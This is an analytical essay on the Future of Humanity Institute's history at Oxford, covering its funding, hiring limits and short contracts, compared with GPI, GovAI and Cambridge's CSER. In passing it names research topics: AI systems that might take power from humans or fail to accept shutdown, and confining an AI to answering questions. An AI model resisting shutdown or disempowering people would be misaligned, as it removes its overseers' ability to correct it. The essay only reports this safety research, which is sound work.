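| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $3.1m | Research scholars |

The Martin School, which is part of the university, funded FHI and several other institutes with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. Its terms were loose. The School wanted FHI to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes dealt with specific ones, and it expected researchers to be able to explain how their work might change the world. FHI therefore had two hosts in practice. The faculty employed its staff and judged them by the standards of philosophy, while the School funded subjects that few outside funders would have supported.

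Amlin's funding had a much narrower purpose. Insurers were relying on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, so a single error could hurt many companies at once. Amlin wanted to know whether this might cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–8. FHI studied the biases and systemic risks involved, and in 2015 the collaboration produced a scoring system for systemic risk. FHI later passed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, although Ough says Sandberg himself found it "ravishingly interesting".

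FHI would probably never have studied reinsurance without Amlin's money, so this is a better example than ENHANCE of a funder changing what the institute did. But the funder was an insurance company, and the faculty permitted the work, which Sandberg believes was its first collaboration with industry. An independent organisation that needed £0.9 million would have faced the same bargain. The insurance work also didn't displace AI research, which FHI was expanding in the same years.

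### How AI became a main subject

AI was one of the risks that most worried FHI's members from early on, but it wasn't a core part of their academic research until about 2011. Sandberg's account suggests that this was because they hadn't yet realised how deep the subject was, rather than because the faculty or the need for respectable papers had held them back. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing as he found more to the subject than he had expected. He eventually abandoned the original plan, and the chapter became *Superintelligence*.

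Bostrom took about five years to write the book. A funder expecting the promised book on existential risk might have objected, as might a department that needed him to teach. He was free to let one chapter of the promised book grow into a different one, and he discussed drafts with a study group at FHI that wrote its own papers in parallel. This is a clear case of protected space for research, and Oxford provided much of that protection.

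In 2011, FHI secured a second round of funding from the Martin School for research on the social impact of "future transformative technologies". FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. The timing suggests that the School's money helped, though Sandberg does not say who paid their salaries. The School's programme was broad enough to also support very different work, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs.

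FHI also began to hold conferences on AI. At the first, in January 2011, it circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main lecture at another in 2013. Oxford employed people to work on controlling advanced AI, and hosted meetings about it, several years before the subject became fashionable.

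FHI's early alignment papers look philosophical, and the form of this research is where one would most expect a philosophy faculty's influence to show. In 2012 Bostrom argued in *Minds and Machines* that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. In the same journal, he, Armstrong and Sandberg discussed whether people could safely confine an AI to answering questions. But neither paper needed a laboratory, and in 2012 there were few AI systems on which anyone could have tested such ideas.

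A few years later FHI's researchers were publishing at AI conferences. Sandberg says that they were interested in the technical work itself, but also wanted to convince AI practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Its members wrote about learning human values from people's behaviour and about human supervision of systems that learn by trial and error, and Armstrong worked on making an AI accept shutdown. FHI was still trying to make its work recognisable as academic research, but now to computer scientists. The philosophy faculty valued well-cited journal papers, so FHI had little to gain from its host by writing for AI conferences.

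Ough writes that FHI's researchers were among the first to do empirical work on alignment. One of them, Jan Leike, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another, Owain Evans, worked with two of FHI's research scholars on a test of truthfulness that major AI developers still used in 2024.

### A large grant and a shortage of staff

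Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of £1.62 million was meant to make hiring easier at FHI. According to the Open Philanthropy page, FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, then about £327,000, and spend the rest on new junior staff. Larger reserves would let FHI offer jobs before it knew whether grant applications had succeeded, and keep staff on between grants. Such reserves are especially valuable under Oxford's current rules, which don't let a centre appoint anyone until it has funds for the whole contract.

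Open Philanthropy's 2018 award had designated uses, although Sandberg calls the funder's support unrestricted. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future). The largest portions were for the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity researchers and the AI governance team. Technical alignment was not among them, and nothing suggests that Oxford influenced that choice.

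Some of the money also depended on successful hiring, so slow recruitment could both leave posts empty and delay the funds for later ones. A large part of the grant went unspent, but Sandberg doesn't say how much. An anonymous commenter on Sandberg's report claims that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but the passage quoted in support doesn't contain that number. It is unclear which posts stayed empty. If each part of the award was underspent in the same proportion, the shortfall would have affected research scholars, biosecurity and governance more than alignment.

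Open Philanthropy continued to support FHI after the freeze began. Its $3.1 million grant for research scholars, payable over two years through the university, is dated 2021, when FHI was supposedly unable to raise money. Oxford may have made an exception, or FHI may never have been able to use all the money. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 towards FHI's administration through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, perhaps because some costs were easier to pay from outside the university. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had granted FHI more than $20 million, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

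Money could not remove the limits on whom FHI could appoint. Sandberg says that senior people from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. This is probably somewhat overstated, since the engineer Eric Drexler joined in 2011 and the political scientist Allan Dafoe in 2017, but two exceptions in 19 years are compatible with a serious obstacle. Sandberg also says that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and that this in practice blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. He does not name them or say what they would have worked on.

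Ough notes that new staff also had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, however generous FHI's donors were. This probably made experimental alignment work harder to staff than theory. A machine-learning researcher could earn far more at a company, while pay limits would have mattered little to a philosopher, whose alternative was usually another university.

These obstacles may help to explain the weaknesses that Open Philanthropy saw in FHI in 2017. It thought that the institute's technical proficiency in machine learning was somewhat limited and that junior researchers received little senior supervision. An experienced machine-learning researcher could have improved both. However, the foundation attributed the lack of supervision to Bostrom's deliberate decision about how to spend his time. It also noted with approval that several recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning, so the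 faculty was evidently allowing such hires at junior level.

### Two or three years at a time

FHI chose to use short contracts and extend only about 30% of them because the university made dismissals difficult. Sandberg defends the practice, saying it let FHI take a chance on people who might not work out. He also thinks it favoured those who loved the work over "careerists".

In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Richard Chappell accepted that short contracts can be a good way to try out untested junior researchers, but objected that they exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. He argued that such people may have a lot to contribute and that their caution does not make them careerists. Another commenter worried about the effect of insecure jobs on mental health, and suggested that future institutes should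 set up outside universities and offer reasonable job security.

Chappell's objection seems right to me about who was likely to apply, and it is more serious for FHI than for most centres. FHI's contracts deterred the experienced researchers who could have supervised its junior staff, and the faculty also made it hard to appoint such people. A two-year contract also discourages projects that take a year to set up. But Oxford was not solely to blame. FHI lived on grants that usually lasted only a few years, and an independent organisation with the same income would have struggled to promise anyone a permanent job.

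### The Covid forecasts

The best-documented project that Oxford's rules held back was Epidemic Forecasting, which was unrelated to AI and combined mathematical models with the judgements of skilled forecasters. In early 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, left alignment work for a full year to run it. He says in *What we tried* that he spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then recruited colleagues from FHI and friends from the Czech effective altruism community.

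The project's website gave estimates of the true number of infections in most countries, and showed what might happen under weaker or stronger restrictions. The team advised several state governments in Pakistan, but it lacked capacity and turned away many other clients, including the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. Its paper on which restrictions worked appeared in *Science*.

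By June 2020 the team believed it could forecast the second wave about three months ahead with $100,000 to $500,000 in funding. A large funder from outside effective altruism was willing to give $100,000. Kulveit and Leech (2022) write in *How we failed* that Oxford could not accept the money in a way that would let the team contract superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in time. Ough says the money was partly for external software engineers. Either way, FHI's difficulty was in paying outsiders quickly.

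The team next tried to receive the money through a charity. The funder could not give to a charity it hadn't vetted, and vetting would have been too slow and costly for a donation of this size. No effective altruist funder stepped in, and the expansion did not happen.

This is good evidence that a host stopped a specific piece of work. The project had a name, a date, a team with a track record and a willing funder. It came several months before the hiring and fundraising freeze, so Oxford's ordinary procedures were enough to stop it. But Oxford was only one of the obstacles, and the project would have survived if the funder had been more flexible or another donor had replaced it. Kulveit and Leech criticise all of these parties, while acknowledging an obvious conflict of interest. A larger Covid project would, if anything, have kept more of FHI's researchers away from alignment.

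Academic publishing also changed the project's research. The first version of the paper on restrictions included an online survey of how much people disliked them, asking for example how two weeks of closed bars compared with two months of compulsory masks. The results let the team weigh each measure's costs against its benefits, which is what governments most needed to know. Reviewers found the costs subjective and the economic methods out of place in an epidemiology paper, and the team eventually removed the analysis. In the discussion under Kulveit and Leech's post, Kulveit explained that a much worse journal would probably have printed it, but far fewer people would have noticed. The team chose a more influential paper over a more complete one. A group outside any university would have faced the same reviewers.

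### What FHI gained from Oxford

FHI's staff did not have to teach, and Ough reports that the pressure to publish in traditional academic ways fell over time. Bostrom deserves much of the credit, since he saw it as his job to protect talented people from distractions. But the arrangement also depended on the faculty, which for about 15 years tolerated an institute whose members did not teach the faculty's students or reliably produce the kind of papers it valued.

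FHI could also publish work itself, as technical reports. It was doing so by 2008, when the brain emulation roadmap came out, so researchers could publish unconventional ideas even in the lean early years. The best example from later years is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Much safety research treated advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler argued that such an agent would often be unnecessary, because a range of specialised AI services could provide many of the same benefits with fewer of the risks, and would be closer to what engineers and companies were likely to build.

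Drexler's report challenged a way of thinking that Bostrom's own book had done much to popularise. FHI published it under its own name, so Drexler did not have to persuade a journal that the argument belonged to philosophy or computer science. But technical reports counted for little by the faculty's standards, so the more FHI published this way, the less recognised research its host could point to.

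Oxford's name also protected the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Bostrom wrote in his 2018 poem that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule", and Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once met with sneers. According to the closing statement on FHI's website, those topics had survived precariously "at the margins of a single philosophy department". An obscure private institute with the same interests would have found it harder to attract leading scientists to its conferences or to be taken seriously by Parliament. It is difficult to say how much harder, since Bostrom's own reputation was growing at the same time.

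### Fewer researchers or different questions

FHI's work on AI began with general arguments about intelligent machines, then expanded to technical papers and experiments, and from 2017 FHI built a large governance team. Oxford's rules cannot explain these changes, because FHI's place in the faculty stayed the same throughout. The growth of *Superintelligence*, advances in machine learning, the scepticism of AI researchers and Open Philanthropy's money explain them much better.

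Oxford's influence is more likely to show in the fact that FHI never became a large experimental laboratory with senior machine-learning researchers and a staff of engineers. The appointment rules, pay scale and short contracts would all have made that difficult, while hindering theorists much less. This makes it hard to separate Oxford's effect on the amount of research from its effect on the choice of questions, since a centre that cannot assemble a team of engineers will not choose a question that needs one.

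FHI's final years partly fit this pattern. As it shrank, it started a programme to study digital minds, including whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and another on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. Both needed few people and little equipment. But Bostrom had been writing about the experiences of digital minds since 2006, and machine-learning researchers had excellent opportunities elsewhere by then, so FHI might have moved in this direction under any host.

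I think Oxford mainly reduced the amount of alignment research FHI did. It probably also made large experiments less likely, but I am much less sure of that. The one blocked project that Sandberg's colleagues have described in detail was about Covid, and neither the names nor the research plans of the candidates FHI failed to hire are public. A rejected application from a senior machine-learning researcher describing their planned experiments would greatly strengthen the case that Oxford changed the direction of FHI's research.

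## How other groups in the same Oxford faculty fared

If the Faculty of Philosophy's rules held FHI back, they should also have held back other groups in the faculty. FHI shared the faculty with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) from 2018 and with the Institute for Ethics in AI from 2021. FHI also contained the Centre for the Governance of AI until 2021. These groups all dealt with the same faculty office, pay scales and appointment procedures, so they are closer comparisons for FHI than centres at other universities.

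| Group | Years in the faculty | Director | Main disciplines | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005–2024 | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, with mathematics, computer science and economics | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy |
| GPI | 2018–2025 | Hilary Greaves, then Eva Vivalt | Philosophy, economics and psychology | Open Philanthropy and private donors |
| GovAI | 2018–2021, inside FHI | Allan Dafoe | Political science and policy | Partly Open Philanthropy, through FHI |
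| Institute for Ethics in AI | Since 2021 | Edward Harcourt (current) | Philosophy, law, social science and computer science | Stephen Schwarzman |

### An institute built for academic journals

GPI studied how people and institutions with limited resources could do the most good. It opened in January 2018 under Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* describes a five-year general support grant of £2.4 million, paid through the charity Americans for Oxford. FHI's 2018 award was more than five times as large but less flexible.

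The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) said on its website that it gave priority to projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce, but it expected staff to follow the conventional route of writing them up for leading journals. In an early job advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, it asked for an outstanding record of research suitable for top economics journals and listed regular papers in them among the duties. The post had no teaching load and lasted four years, with a possible extension.

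Fellows had to spend at least half their time on GPI's research agenda, which they would help to set. A four-year post therefore guaranteed the institute two years of work on its own questions, about as much as FHI could get from a two-year contract. Fellows could spend the rest of their time on whatever would help them get a permanent job. GPI welcomed applicants who expected to leave for a faculty position elsewhere after a year or two. Such people need papers that other economists respect, so much of the pressure to write for journals came from future employers rather than from Oxford.

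The faculty's procedures also let GPI select people who shared its interests. Longlisted candidates answered questions about effective altruism and global priorities research in a 20-minute video, which went to the selection committee. The research paper they submitted could be on any topic in economics.

This advertisement complicates Sandberg's complaint that FHI could hardly ever appoint senior people from outside philosophy. GPI advertised the post in partnership with the Department of Economics, which made the fellows associate members, gave them desks and might invite shortlisted candidates to present their research. The "senior" post was for experienced postdocs and paid less than £50,000 a year. But GPI's second director, Vivalt, was an established economist on leave from the University of Toronto, so the philosophy faculty was willing to let an economist run one of its institutes.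 FHI might have had less trouble hiring senior computer scientists if it had reached a similar arrangement with their department.

### What GPI published on AI

The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists publications by its staff, its affiliates at other universities and outside contributors to its working papers. The list has 35 entries on AI, one of which appears under both philosophy and psychology.

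| Part of the list | Entries | In journals, including forthcoming | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy: risks from AI | 13 | 6 | Could AI take power from humans? Would it accept shutdown? |
| Philosophy: digital minds | 9 | 5 | Could AI systems be conscious, and what would people owe them? |
| Economics: risks and opportunities from AI | 5 | 3 | How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth? |
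| Psychology: AI and digital minds | 8 | 1 | What do experts and the public believe about AI sentience? |

Half of the 22 philosophy entries on AI were published in journals, including several in well-regarded general ones such as *Philosophical Studies* and *The Philosophical Quarterly*. The share was similar for papers on the ethics of future generations, GPI's original speciality, where 19 of 40 were published in journals. GPI's philosophy papers on AI were apparently no harder to publish than its other work. The comparison is rough, because the AI papers are newer and more of them may still have been under review when GPI closed.

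Three researchers, Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley and David Thorstad, wrote or co-wrote ten of the 13 papers on AI risk. Bales examined the arguments that AI might disempower humanity. Thornley worked on making AI systems accept shutdown, most recently in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). Thorstad argued against the hypothesis that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, an idea central to *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote while working in the same faculty.

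GPI started working on AI late. Apart from a 2022 paper on computational ethics, every dated entry on AI is from 2023 or later. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described AI only as a possible new topic and said the institute was still exploring whether it had anything useful to contribute. It later hired a few people to work on the subject. The change followed the arrival of a new director and coincided with an enormous growth of interest in AI everywhere, so the host had little to do with it. But the faculty allowed the change in roughly the same years that FHI was unable to hire.

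That makes it hard to believe the faculty objected to research on AI catastrophe as such, though it may have objected to how FHI did it. GPI's papers needed very little beyond salaries, so they don't show whether the faculty could have hosted a laboratory with engineers and a large computing budget.

In economics, GPI relied on people Oxford did not employ. The list marks Charles Jones, who wrote on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and Philip Trammell, who co-wrote a review of growth under very advanced AI, as affiliates rather than staff. Vivalt wanted many more affiliates. An economist who keeps a job at another university can contribute without an Oxford contract, visa or appointment panel, so affiliation is an easy way around a slow host. It would have helped FHI less, because few universities employed anyone to work on its questions.

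### The closure of GPI

After FHI closed in April 2024, a commenter under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called GPI the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford and said GPI "seems to have navigated Oxford better". GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI.

No reason for GPI's closure is public. Its own history gives only the date, and Oxford does not appear to have explained the decision. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons, leaving Bales as acting director. While preparing to leave, Vivalt acknowledged that funding was less plentiful than before but denied that this was why GPI had decided to run a student fellowship programme less often, saying instead that the programme took up a massive amount of researchers' time and that most of its value came from a few participants. The lack of a permanent director, scarcer money or a decision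 by the faculty could each have ended GPI.

Before it closed, GPI kept recruiting while FHI had to stop. One forum user objected that GPI managed this only by hiring through the Forethought Foundation, an outside organisation. A former FHI researcher replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees, and the advertisement for the economics post does place it in the Faculty of Philosophy. So a conventional institute could work normally in this faculty for seven years, whereas FHI could not in its last three. There is no record of a dispute involving GPI, so it is unknown whether its conventional habits would have protected it in one.

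GPI's research has also continued since it closed. PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* announced a meeting for June 2026 in the university's new humanities building, with AI among the topics. Andreas Mogensen, one of GPI's most prolific philosophers, now leads a Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* offers two four-year posts on much the same terms as GPI's, including the rule about half the researcher's time. Applicants need publications in top philosophy journals, or the potential to produce them, while the ability to do research on AI is "desirable but not essential". Greaves, still at Oxford, is among the speakers in PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, planned for December 2026.

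LSE could take on this research with few changes because any good philosophy department knows how to judge it. FHI's combination of philosophy, forecasting, engineering and technical reports lacked this advantage. The drawback is that a group hired on these terms will do AI research mainly in forms that philosophers recognise.

### Why the governance team left

GovAI became independent in 2021 to escape bureaucracy, according to Sandberg. When GovAI announced the move, it said it had chosen to leave because Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university had said that he could not hold both appointments and that GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he kept his Oxford one.

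GovAI also said in the announcement that it had considered independence before. It expected independence to greatly reduce its administrative overhead, which could mean less paperwork, a smaller share of its grants going to the university, or both. It wanted to expand its activities, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so Oxford had become less useful to it as a base.

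The two explanations are compatible, with the refusal as the trigger and bureaucracy as a reason not to look harder for a way to stay. GovAI's version is better evidence about the trigger because it is specific and dates from the time. But GovAI had a reason to be tactful, because several FHI researchers who planned to work with the new organisation, including Toby Ord and Ben Garfinkel, still needed the university's approval.

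Oxford's refusal to share an employee with an AI company is one of its few specific refusals on record, and it concerned a job rather than a research question. Oxford had let GovAI do research with DeepMind, though. GovAI's 2020 annual report lists *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with DeepMind researchers while he was an associate professor at Oxford. GovAI later said its research on cooperative AI had led to a $15 million philanthropic foundation.

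### A conflict of interest

GovAI planned to keep Dafoe as a co-leader after he joined DeepMind, and a reader of the announcement saw this as a severe conflict of interest. GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies, and such regulation could lower Alphabet's share price. Its research agenda included questions such as when governments should take control of AI companies and what legal tools they could use. The reader wanted to know how having a DeepMind employee as a leader would affect this work.

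A member of GovAI replied that it would go on studying regulation, and that its policy research had so far been cautious, seldom calling for more or less regulation or praising particular companies. GovAI intended to appoint another co-leader and a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest over a piece of research, such as a ranking of AI companies by how responsible they were, would withdraw from the decision. After its relaunch, GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy and said that it did not accept money from private companies. The reader welcomed this and asked GovAI to rule out such funding permanently.

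These were reasonable safeguards, but the reply was not entirely reassuring. An organisation anxious not to offend companies would also produce research that seldom judges them or calls for tighter rules. Dafoe could withdraw from decisions about a ranking of AI companies, but a conflict of interest could discourage staff from proposing one.

GovAI did not say why Oxford had refused the dual appointment. If the university was worried about a conflict of interest, its rule protected the independence of GovAI's research, and the new organisation had to protect that independence itself. If the university was merely applying a rigid employment rule, it lost a successful research group and gained very little.

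### GovAI before and after independence

GovAI's staff changed gradually. Its current director, Garfinkel, was one of the FHI researchers who helped with the move. The new organisation expected most of its collaborators to have jobs elsewhere, as most of its members already did. A host's appointment rules matter less to such a network than they did to FHI, which wanted people in the same building.

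The topics changed more. The agenda that GovAI took with it from Oxford contained very broad questions, such as whether governments would come to treat AI research as a matter of national security. GovAI's annual report for 2024 describes work that was much more practical. Its researchers argued for internal auditors at AI companies and designed a rubric for assessing the companies' safety frameworks. They also began to study safety cases with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. For example, a developer might argue that a model's hacking abilities are too weak to increase the risk of cyberattacks significantly.

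Independence alone does not seem to explain this change. In the discussion of the 2021 announcement, GovAI's representative said that the group had already been producing more research with concrete advice for policymakers during its last one or two years at Oxford. The representative attributed the increase to the maturing of the field, policymakers' growing desire to regulate AI, and some staff members' interest in policy. Demand for such advice then grew much stronger. GovAI's annual report for 2023 describes governments and companies that felt pressure to act on AI but had few concrete proposals to choose from.

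GovAI's publications do not suggest that it left Oxford to escape academic standards. It still lists *Science*, *International Organization* and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS among the places where its researchers have published, alongside opinion pieces in the *Washington Post* and *Lawfare*. Independence may have helped GovAI grow and respond quickly to governments, but its interest in practical policy began while it was still at Oxford.

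### Schwarzman's institute and other homes at Oxford

The Institute for Ethics in AI exists because of a gift from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. According to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the university announced the institute in June 2019 and launched it in February 2021 with a panel discussion on AI and democratic culture. The launch came a few months after the freeze on FHI began.

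Apart from the timing, there is no evidence that the faculty traded FHI for Oxford's new AI institute. One forum commenter suspected that Oxford was reconsidering FHI because of the new institute. This is possible, since an AI institute with a major donor and a conventional remit might have made FHI seem less necessary. But Oxford had announced its plan for the institute more than a year before the freeze, and FHI survived for three years after the institute launched.

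The new Institute for Ethics in AI took medical ethics as its model. Its *About the Institute* observes that philosophers did a great deal to develop that field 40 years ago, and the institute hopes to do the same for AI. It brings together philosophy, law, social science and computer science, but describes itself as anchored in philosophy. Its early appointments included Carissa Véliz, a philosopher of privacy, as an associate professor with a fellowship at Hertford College. By contrast, FHI had mostly offered short research contracts.

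The Institute for Ethics in AI includes safety and governance in its mission, but its research themes do not include alignment. They are human rights, governance, health and care, the family, and the similarities and differences between human and artificial intelligence. The institute publishes white papers and blogs as well as academic work, and produces apps and open-source code, so the faculty evidently accepts some outputs that are not journal papers. A LessWrong commenter who mourned FHI could recall many important ideas from FHI but none from the institute. That is one FHI admirer's opinion of an institute that was then three years old, but it suggests that the two groups' audiences overlapped little.

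Oxford's statement on closing FHI, quoted in the same discussion, predicted that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue to work in the field, and some have. The Oxford Martin School, which paid for much of FHI's first decade, now has an AI Governance Initiative led by the political scientist Robert Trager, who had also worked with GovAI. Ord joined it after many years at FHI. The initiative concentrates on governance, including how countries might verify that others are keeping agreements on AI. A former member of FHI could still study AI risk at Oxford, but outside the philosophy faculty and in a narrower role.

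The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's partner in its early research on human enhancement, seems to have moved up a level within the university. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *MSt in Practical Ethics* places the old centre in the Faculty of Philosophy. *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*, from Oxford's Humanities Division, reports that the division, which sits above the faculty, took charge of appointing the director after the centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute. If the institute did move up, FHI's attempt to find a different home within Oxford was not unrealistic in principle. FHI may simply have lacked a sponsor willing to take it.

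### One faculty, different circumstances

Because these groups shared a faculty, its general rules cannot explain the differences between them. From 2018 they also had the same faculty chair, Chris Timpson, whom several of FHI's former staff associate with worsening relations. Yet GPI hired, moved into AI and appointed an economist as its director, and a new AI institute opened. The freeze on FHI must have depended on something about FHI itself or its relationship with the faculty.

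The comparison cannot show why the groups fared differently, because they differed in too many ways. GPI was new and had none of FHI's old quarrels, its director came from the faculty's own discipline, and it wrote for journals the faculty valued. GovAI was part of FHI, so it was not a separate test of the faculty's attitude. The Institute for Ethics in AI has its headquarters in a building named after its donor, which would make a faculty more patient with it.

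The groups also worked on AI at different times. By the time GPI's philosophers wrote about AI takeover, respectable journals were willing to publish them, partly because of FHI's earlier work. This may be part of the reason GPI looked like the more conventional institute.

By August 2025 the two institutes in the faculty that had worked most on catastrophic risks from AI had closed, while the Institute for Ethics in AI remained. This could reflect the faculty's preferences, but both closed institutes also depended on Open Philanthropy and had close ties to effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered badly from Bankman-Fried's fraud. Knowing why GPI closed would help to separate these explanations. If its funders withdrew, its closure is weak evidence about Oxford. If the faculty turned down money to continue it, then publishing in the right journals was not enough to protect an institute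 there.

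## Centres at Cambridge and Berkeley

Oxford's dispute with FHI may have depended on a few people in one faculty. If universities in general create difficulties for AI risk centres, groups elsewhere should have met similar pressures. Cambridge still has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), and Berkeley still has the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

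Most of the evidence about the centres comes from their own reports and from job advertisements. The centres wrote the reports for boards, donors and supporters, so they had little reason to mention disputes. The advertisements are more useful because a university has to state a job's duties and contract length accurately.

### Cambridge's well-placed founders

Three people founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012: Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the centre's *About us*, they wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing humanity's long-term future.

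FHI helped to set up CSER and considered this one of its highest priorities. In *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, the FHI member who became CSER's acting manager reported that Bostrom was one of the centre's principal investigators, alongside Price, Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta. CSER was first based at a Cambridge research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, which provided logistical support, so it did not begin inside a single-discipline teaching faculty.

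Rees and Price did not depend on CSER for their positions, and Rees would have remained Astronomer Royal even if the university had turned against the centre. Bostrom was famous outside Oxford, but FHI had nobody of comparable rank within the university to speak for it. But CSER's founders had other jobs, and its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, three years after it was founded. Cambridge's procedures may have contributed to the delay, though a new centre with no full-time leader and little money would have been slow anywhere.

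In 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years. No single funder ever made a commitment nearly as long to the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to the institute was larger but covered three years.

### How much of CSER's work concerned AI

CSER has always studied several kinds of risk, and AI's share of its work has varied.

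| Year | Evidence | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Conference in Puerto Rico that CSER helped to organise | The whole subject |
| 2020 | Report on the previous four months | One of four research themes, and the subject of one of six peer-reviewed papers |
| 2022 | Highlights of the year's work | Part of the advice to governments, while the two papers singled out were about climate change and volcanoes |
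| 2024 | Advertisement for two assistant professors | One of 12 examples of suitable specialisms |
| 2025 | Research interests of the new director | AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, alongside nuclear war and climate change |

The 2020 figures come from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020). The centre's other papers in those four months included one on the ethics of human extinction and one that modelled the decline of the Roman Empire mathematically. Six papers are too few to establish a trend. The highlights for 2022 appear in a grant summary, the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), where a centre would naturally put its most widely reported papers.

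Cambridge does not seem to have pushed CSER away from AI. The founders meant to cover every threat to humanity's survival, and AI had its own centre, CFI, from 2016. Funders also paid for work on other subjects. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a grant, directed by Rees from 2019 to 2022, for work on dangers such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. CSER used it to hire specialists in communication and public policy. CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertises a more recent post on environmental risk, funded by the Grantham Foundation.

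CSER could also hire technical people. In 2020 it recruited John Burden, a computer scientist working on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), for a project on the risks of artificial general intelligence. It was also looking for up to four researchers from any relevant field, with money that lasted until August 2024, the kind of flexible funding FHI had wanted in its early years. However, Burden's post was junior. FHI could also fill junior posts, and Sandberg's complaint was about senior ones.

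Some of FHI's admirers think it met a better fate than the Cambridge centres, because they believe a group that accommodates its university ends up with safe, empty ideas. CSER's papers don't fit that description very well. "Climate Endgame", one of its best-known publications of 2022, explored catastrophic outcomes of climate change. But these admirers have a point if they care mainly about alignment, which has never been more than a small part of CSER's work.

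### A five-year post and a one-year post

In 2023, Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a five-year post. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended a grant of $1 million, says that CSER could not have recruited a director, or one of this calibre, without its support. According to CSER's *New CSER Director*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, stayed to concentrate on AI governance and safety.

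The grant, from a foundation best known for its concern about AI, paid for a director with quite different interests. Connelly was planning a history of the end of the world, covering nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements. But he thought the secrecy of early nuclear research held lessons for AI, as he explained in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*.

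Connelly left after about a year and a half to become Columbia's vice dean for AI initiatives. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advertised for a successor in *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), this time for one year in the first instance. The post might become permanent, "conditional on the success" of a new master's course. The duties of this one-year post included securing CSER's longevity within the university.

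In May 2024 Cambridge's General Board proposed a professorship of social anthropology for Melissa Leach, the new executive director of the Cambridge Conservation Initiative, another interdisciplinary body (*Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Professorship*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2024). She would hold the chair while running the centre. By contrast, when CSER advertised its director's post six months later, it mentioned no such chair. There was no obvious discipline to attach one to, since the previous director was a historian and the next, S. M. Amadae, who would arrive in March 2025, was a political scientist.

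CSER has since obtained its own chair. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Rees, gave several million dollars to endow the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. An endowment pays a salary from investment income, so the post need not end when a grant does. In Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", so even its co-founder did not regard CSER as permanent more than ten years after its founding.

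### What the Institute for Technology and Humanity changed

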